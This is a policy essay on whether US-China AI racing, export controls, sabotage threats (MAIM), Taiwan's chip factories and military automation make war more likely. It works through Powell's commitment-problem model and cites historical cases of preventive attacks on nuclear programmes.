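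The most serious objection to sharing safety research is that much of it makes models better. The effect can be large. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to those of a 175-billion-parameter model without that training. If an American laboratory had shared the method with China as a safety measure, it would have handed over one of the most valuable advances in the field.

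Bucknall and colleagues recommend choosing areas of cooperation carefully. A way to confirm how much computing power someone used, for example, does not strengthen the other side. Publication also weakens the objection, because cooperation strengthens a rival only if it provides something the rival could not have read or soon worked out alone. OpenAI described its method openly, and Chinese developers adopted it without a joint project.

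The objection is stronger for military systems. Commanders hesitate to use a drone that might fire on their own troops, so a technique that made it reliable could lead them to deploy thousands more. But the United States has a good reason to want Chinese systems to be reliable, just as it wanted the Soviet Union to have secure locks on its nuclear weapons. A malfunction in either country's forces could start a war that neither wants.

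Which effect matters more depends on the technique. Suppose again that accidents and misreadings account for a fifth of the risk of war. A safety technique that halved the risk from these causes would cut the total by a tenth. Sharing it would be worthwhile unless it raised the risk of deliberate war, the other four-fifths, by more than an eighth. A procedure for shutting down a runaway agent should pass this test easily. A method that lets an agent carry out long and complicated orders without supervision might fail it, because an army would want that method for the same reasons a software company would.

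## Do racing and denial make war more likely?

Critics of competition object to racing, which means trying to build the most powerful AI first, and to denial, which means keeping chips and knowledge from the other side. Either policy could change the balance of power so quickly that the country losing ground would rather fight now than bargain later. Even if the United States shared nothing with China, Beijing could attack before the American lead became permanent. These critics think this is a greater danger than arming a rival.

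### When a declining state attacks

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) worked out how large and how fast such a change has to be. In a simplified version of his model, states A and B divide a prize worth 1 in every period. A would win a war with probability *p*<sub>1</sub> now, but only *p*<sub>2</sub> from the next period on. War settles the dispute for good and reduces each side's payoff by *c* in every period. Both sides value a gain in the next period at *d* times the same gain today.

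Fighting now is worth (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *c*) ÷ (1 − *d*) to A. If A waits, B can at most let it have the whole prize for one period, which is worth 1. After that B is stronger and has to offer only what A could get by fighting then, *p*<sub>2</sub> − *c* per period. As long as *p*<sub>2</sub> is greater than *c*, A therefore attacks if

*p*<sub>1</sub> − *d* × *p*<sub>2</sub> > (1 − *d*)(1 + *c*)

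If *p*<sub>1</sub> = 0.7, *d* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.1, fighting is worth 0.6 per period to A, or 6 in total. If A's chance of winning is about to fall to 0.5, waiting is worth at most 1 + 9 × 0.4 = 4.6, so A attacks. A would also attack if its chance were about to fall to any other value below about 0.66. But if the war would cost each side more than 0.6 per period, as a nuclear war might, no fall is large enough to make A attack, because fighting would be worth less than 1 in total and B could offer A that much in the first period alone.

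The threshold depends heavily on how much B will demand once it is strong. The calculation above assumes that B keeps everything the two sides save by not fighting. In Powell's own version, the declining state makes the offers, so A keeps those savings. The table shows how far A's chance of winning has to fall from 0.7 before A attacks under each assumption.

| Cost of war to each side | If B keeps the savings from peace | If A keeps them |
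|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Below 0.66 | Below 0.46 |
| 0.2 | Below 0.64 | Below 0.24 |
| 0.3 | Below 0.63 | Below 0.03 |
| 0.4 | Below 0.62 | No fall is enough |
| 0.7 | No fall is enough | No fall is enough |

A state that expects harsh treatment later will go to war over a much smaller decline in power. Americans who promise "complete dominance", as Aschenbrenner does, give Beijing a reason to expect harsh treatment.

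A faster shift in power can also make war more likely. Suppose war costs 0.1 and A gets whatever is saved by avoiding it. If A's chance of winning drops from 0.7 to 0.4 in one period, waiting is worth at most 5.5 to A, less than the 6 it can get by fighting. If the same drop takes three equal steps, B can let A have the whole prize for three periods before cutting A's share to half. Waiting is then worth about 6.4, so A keeps the peace.

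The model assumes that both sides know the odds, that B can't slow its own rise, and that war ends A's decline. The last assumption is especially doubtful for AI. Bombing data centres would probably delay a rival by only a year or two, after which the attacker would face the same decline and an angrier enemy. The theory is also hard to check against history because, as *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* points out, statistical tests need a measure of how leaders expected power to shift, and records show only how it did shift.

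Powell describes another way competition can lead to war. A state that has to keep arming forever to deter a rival may eventually expect to lose more by arming than by fighting a war that removes the threat. An AI race would add to the cost of arming, though companies would do much of the spending anyway for commercial reasons.

### Would an AI race shift power that fast?

Katzke and Futerman warn that China might attack an American superintelligence project before it was finished. They say the technology would give a decisive lead only if it brought a sudden leap in military power and stopped the other side from retaliating with nuclear weapons. If progress were slower, rivals would keep up.

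If both conditions hold, Katzke and Futerman argue, the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would hold back if it expected the other to. Suppose each government values joint restraint at 3, racing alone at 2, a race between both at 1, and holding back while the other races at 0. It should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do so. But if racing alone were worth 4, it would do better to race whatever the other did. Katzke and Futerman rate racing alone below joint restraint because the winner could provoke a war, lose control of its AI or lose its democracy, so a government that dismisses those dangers won't see a trust dilemma.

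They propose inspection as the remedy. They expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI, whereas Vaynman and Volpe expect military and civilian AI to be very hard to distinguish. So far, the companies that train the most capable models also sell them to the public, which supports Vaynman and Volpe's view.

There are good reasons to doubt that power would shift in one jump. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, argues that a country with human-level AI would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons and influence, and might sometimes fail. Fearon makes a similar point in the Perry World House and RAND collection. An AI system might produce a brilliant design for a drone swarm, but people would still have to build the factories, train the troops and settle thousands of small disputes about how to use it. This work would spread the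 shift over several periods, which makes a peaceful deal easier.

Beijing would also have to believe in the danger. According to CNAS, human-level AI is becoming a higher priority for the Chinese government but doesn't guide the country's AI developers as it does those in Silicon Valley. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* adds that influential people in China are more likely than Americans to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues think leaders may dismiss the idea as science fiction and find it hard to imagine a war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They think this could change if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. Leaders have risked nuclear war over a visible threat before, as the United States did over missiles in Cuba in 1962.

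*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) compares three scenarios and judges war unlikely in all of them. It finds that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on human-level AI than to stop a rival from getting one. Powell's model suggests that this is because a state with a monopoly is at its strongest, expects to lose its advantage as others catch up, and may think that its AI would keep its own losses low.

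Most writing about a preventive war over AI focuses on a Chinese attack on an American project, but an American attack on a Chinese project deserves as much attention. CNAS recommends that Washington run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing human-level AI. Such an exercise could show how badly an attack would go, but if Beijing learned of the exercise, it would have another reason to fear an attack.

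Beliefs about AI may matter more than the technology itself. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants who thought the first country to get human-level AI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive American response. That response would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. In a discussion of *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a version of Burdette and Demelash's paper, the newsletter Import AI warns that experts who convince leaders that AI will be extremely powerful may also make them more willing to attack. But keeping leaders ignorant would hardly be safer, since they could then learn the facts in the middle of a crisis.

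### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Some people want to use the threat of attack to keep the peace. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang described Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one country made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as striking data centres. Knowing this, no government would make the bid. The three think that the leading AI powers are already in this position, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage.

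A theory of arms investment supports part of the idea that racing and denial make war more likely. Monteiro's *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* summarises a model he built with Alexandre Debs. In the model, a sudden shift in power usually comes from a government's decision to build something, to which other governments can respond. If they could clearly see it building, the government wouldn't build, because it knows they would attack. Preventive war happens only when they are unsure what the government is doing.

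If a finished superintelligence project were worth 20 to Washington and a sabotaged one meant a loss of 30, Washington would start the project only if it thought the chance of successful sabotage was below 40 per cent. MAIM therefore works only if saboteurs can find the project in time and seriously damage it.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, doubts that the United States and China could deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening to attack each other's AI projects, an idea known as mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). It argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war, and there is no obvious threshold at which to strike. Under nuclear deterrence, a government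 can wait until missiles have landed before it retaliates, whereas under MAIM it would have to attack before the dangerous AI existed.

Poor intelligence would make mistakes common. If one in ten of the largest American training projects were a bid for dominance, and Chinese intelligence flagged 80 per cent of those but also 20 per cent of the ordinary ones, about 70 per cent of the flagged projects would be ordinary. A policy of acting against flagged projects would then mostly damage commercial work, and each mistake could start a conflict.

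Small covert sabotage is more plausible. Around 2010, the Stuxnet computer worm wrecked centrifuges in Iran's uranium plant without starting a war. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the Perry World House and RAND collection, notes that such attacks are hard to deter with threats because the victim may not know whom to punish. The threat of retaliation in kind might also fail to frighten a country that was losing the race, since that country would have less to lose if both sides' AI were damaged.

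Mueller sorts the ways of preventing attacks into protecting the targets, threatening to retaliate and making peace more attractive. Guards, spare data centres and better cybersecurity work without anyone having to believe a promise. But they slow a project down, and a well-protected American project might alarm Beijing more, because China would have to strike early or lose the chance to. Sharing technology is one way to make peace more attractive, but it carries the risks of arming a rival. Mueller also suggests that China might not want to attack. It could let the Americans reach human-level AI first, copy the results and try to put them to better use, in which case it would want American laboratories intact.

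### Whether nuclear weapons would still deter

Most of the case for preventive war depends on superintelligence making nuclear weapons useless. In the Perry World House and RAND collection, Fearon argues that this is very unlikely, because a country would have to destroy all its rival's nuclear weapons in one strike or build a nearly perfect defence.

A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at almost the same moment. Even a very high success rate might not be enough. If 100 weapons each had a 99 per cent chance of being destroyed, there would still be a 63 per cent chance that at least one survived. At 99.9 per cent, the chance of a survivor would be about 10 per cent. These figures assume that each attack succeeds or fails independently, but real attacks would not, and one common fault could save many weapons at once. Fearon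 adds that nobody could test such a strike, so no leader could know these percentages.

The other side would also have time to respond. It could add decoys, cut its command systems off from outside networks, move weapons at random or put them where missile defences don't reach. Fearon suggests that a desperate state could smuggle bombs into its rival's territory in advance. That would preserve deterrence, but an accident or a theft could kill a great many people.

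His comparison with North Korea is persuasive. The United States has a far larger economy than North Korea and thousands more nuclear warheads, but it can't safely invade. Even if AI made the American economy several times larger, invading China would be no safer. Falling behind would then reduce China's wealth and influence but not threaten its survival, and a preventive war would be much harder to justify.

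Fearon's argument weakens the case for racing as much as the case for attacking a country that races. If nobody can win complete dominance, Washington has less reason to pursue it or to fear that China will get it first. But he accepts that AI could make a first strike somewhat more effective, and that rivals would respond with expensive and sometimes dangerous changes to their forces. He thinks the risk would be greatest in an intense crisis, when each side might fear that the other was about to strike. Even if Fearon is right about the technology, a leader who wrongly believed that a disarming strike was possible could be dangerous.

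### What happened to nuclear programmes

Governments have previously had to choose between attacking a rival's programme and living with it. In July 1963 President Kennedy, who regarded a Chinese nuclear bomb as a grave danger, told his negotiator in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against China's programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. American officials also considered air strikes and sabotage by agents from Taiwan.

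Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued against an attack. He said a few Chinese bombs would not change the balance of power much, since China could not use them against the United States without inviting its own destruction, and that air strikes might miss important sites. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack it without provocation, but they left open a strike if a war with China began for some other reason.

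China tested its first bomb a month later. American intelligence had expected it to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium, so an attack on the suspected plutonium plant would not have prevented the test. Less than eight years later, Richard Nixon visited Beijing to improve relations. American officials had greatly overestimated the danger of waiting, though they could not have known that at the time.

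The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected cases from 1941 to 2000 in which states attacked, or seriously considered attacking, an enemy's nuclear programme. They found that states were more likely to do so if they had fought the enemy before, if the enemy was highly autocratic, and if the two had very different foreign policies. An American attack on a Chinese AI programme would fit this pattern better than a Chinese attack on an American one, because the United States is not an autocracy.

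Many of the attacks took place during existing wars, such as the raids on a Norwegian heavy-water plant in the Second World War and the American bombing of Iraq in 1991. The targets almost never had nuclear weapons, though Iraq fired missiles towards Israel's reactor at Dimona during the Gulf War and missed. Governments have considered attacking nuclear-armed rivals, as Moscow may have done in 1969, but have usually held back.

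Some attacks also backfired. After Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger and more secret weapons programme. A country whose data centres were attacked would probably also hide the next ones better. An AI programme would be even harder to stop than a nuclear one, since developers can copy a finished model in hours and keep it anywhere. But a government may see a cyberattack on a data centre as less serious than bombing a reactor, so states may be more willing to sabotage AI than they have been to attack nuclear programmes.

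### Taiwan and its chip factories

China has claimed Taiwan since 1949, decades before anyone made advanced chips there. Chips are therefore more likely to affect when Beijing attacks, and with what consequences, than whether it wants the island. Rendall and colleagues worry that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

Export controls could reduce the risk of war by weakening China's armed forces. But they also reduce what China would lose if a war destroyed Taiwan's chip factories. Suppose American companies get 10 units of AI chips a year from Taiwan and 3 from elsewhere, while China makes 3 and gets none from Taiwan. Destroying the factories would cut the American supply from 13 to 3, the same as China's. If China were also buying 5 units from Taiwan, its own supply would fall from 8 to 3.

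A war would do far more damage than this. In 2024 Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war over Taiwan would cost the world about a tenth of its yearly output, and that China's economy would shrink by about 17 per cent and America's by about 7. These losses should restrain Beijing even if it got no AI chips from the island. China also buys large numbers of less advanced chips from Taiwan. So the factories probably help to keep the peace, but losing them would be a small part of the damage, and a leader willing to accept the rest is unlikely to be deterred by that part.

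Washington has strong reasons both to defend Taiwan's chip factories and to avoid any war in which it might lose them. As new plants open in the United States, Beijing would gain less by destroying the ones in Taiwan, but it might also conclude that Washington would be less willing to fight for the island.

Controls could also make Beijing think its position will worsen with time, as the oil embargo did for Japan in 1941. Powell finds that giving a rival a source of power leads to war only if it shifts the balance of power sharply in one step, since the two sides can adjust to small changes. This suggests that tightening controls gradually is less dangerous than a sudden cut-off. Washington has tightened its limits several times since 2022, and China has responded with controls on rare earths and investment in its own chip industry, without using force. Four years without a war is weak evidence,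 because wars are rare, but it counts against the strongest claims that denial provokes attack.

AI may also affect the fighting. In the Perry World House and RAND collection, Fearon warns that better targeting could help China knock out American bases early in an attack on Taiwan. He still expects AI to favour defenders on the whole, because an attacker has to cross open ground, or about 130 kilometres of water in Taiwan's case, in view of the defender's sensors. The United States could reduce the danger by dispersing and hiding its missiles and aircraft, which would deter China without threatening its survival.

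Politics may matter more than racing or denial. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Xi urged Trump to do the right thing on Taiwan, and Trump said that the United States does not support the island's independence, according to Chinese state media quoted in Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026). If Beijing believes it isn't about to lose Taiwan for good, it has less reason to act early, whatever happens to chips. But Trump's statement could also make an attack more likely if Beijing took it to mean that Washington would not fight.

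### Pressure to automate military decisions

A race could also lead to war by pushing armed forces to rely on AI before they know how well it works. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* reports that in January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a strategy declaring that moving too slowly with military AI is now riskier than moving imperfectly. CSET's *China's AI Arsenal* (2026) describes a similarly rapid push in China.

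Both sides can have good reasons to automate and still end up in more danger. In a hypothetical case, two fleets' sensors each produce ten serious false alarms a year. If officers with time to check order an attack after one false alarm in 1,000, each fleet attacks by mistake about once a century. If automated systems attack after one in 50, each fleet does so about once every five years. An admiral might accept that risk for fear that a fleet waiting for human approval could lose a real battle, and that fear grows once the other fleet has automated. Better AI would lower the error rate, but a race leaves less time to measure it.

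Nuclear forces are a harder case. Rendall and colleagues point out that automation might appeal most to a weaker state that is losing ground, because such a state would worry most about a surprise attack. They cite a Soviet system called the "dead hand", which could order a retaliatory launch if an attack killed the country's leaders. By most accounts, though, people in a bunker still had to take the final step, so even a government that feared a surprise attack kept humans involved.

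American officials say that humans will keep control of nuclear weapons. But Jon Wolfsthal, of the Federation of American Scientists, told Politico, according to Futurism, that he knew of no standing Pentagon guidance on whether and how to use AI in nuclear command and communications. The pledge of human involvement that Bessent described in November 2026 doesn't settle that question either.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that people are more likely than AI to start a nuclear war. Mueller goes further in the Perry World House and RAND collection, arguing that wars don't start by accident and that the historical evidence for this is strong. The record on false alarms and collisions is reassuring, but it comes from a time when people had to decide what to do next, so it is much weaker evidence about forces that can respond to each other in seconds.

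Automation could even make leaders more cautious. Fearon suggests that if both sides feared hidden cyberattacks on their systems, neither could be confident that a complicated operation would work, and each would be slower to start one. Rendall and colleagues worry that a government might instead enter a confrontation without knowing that its systems were already compromised. Who is right depends on whether leaders understand how vulnerable their systems are, and a military that has just spent heavily on AI may be reluctant to tell them.

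Either country could ease the pressure without an agreement. A government whose weapons and command networks can survive an attack doesn't have to decide within minutes whether to respond. Spending on hardened sites and backup communications would give its leaders time to check the machines' output, even if the other side kept racing.
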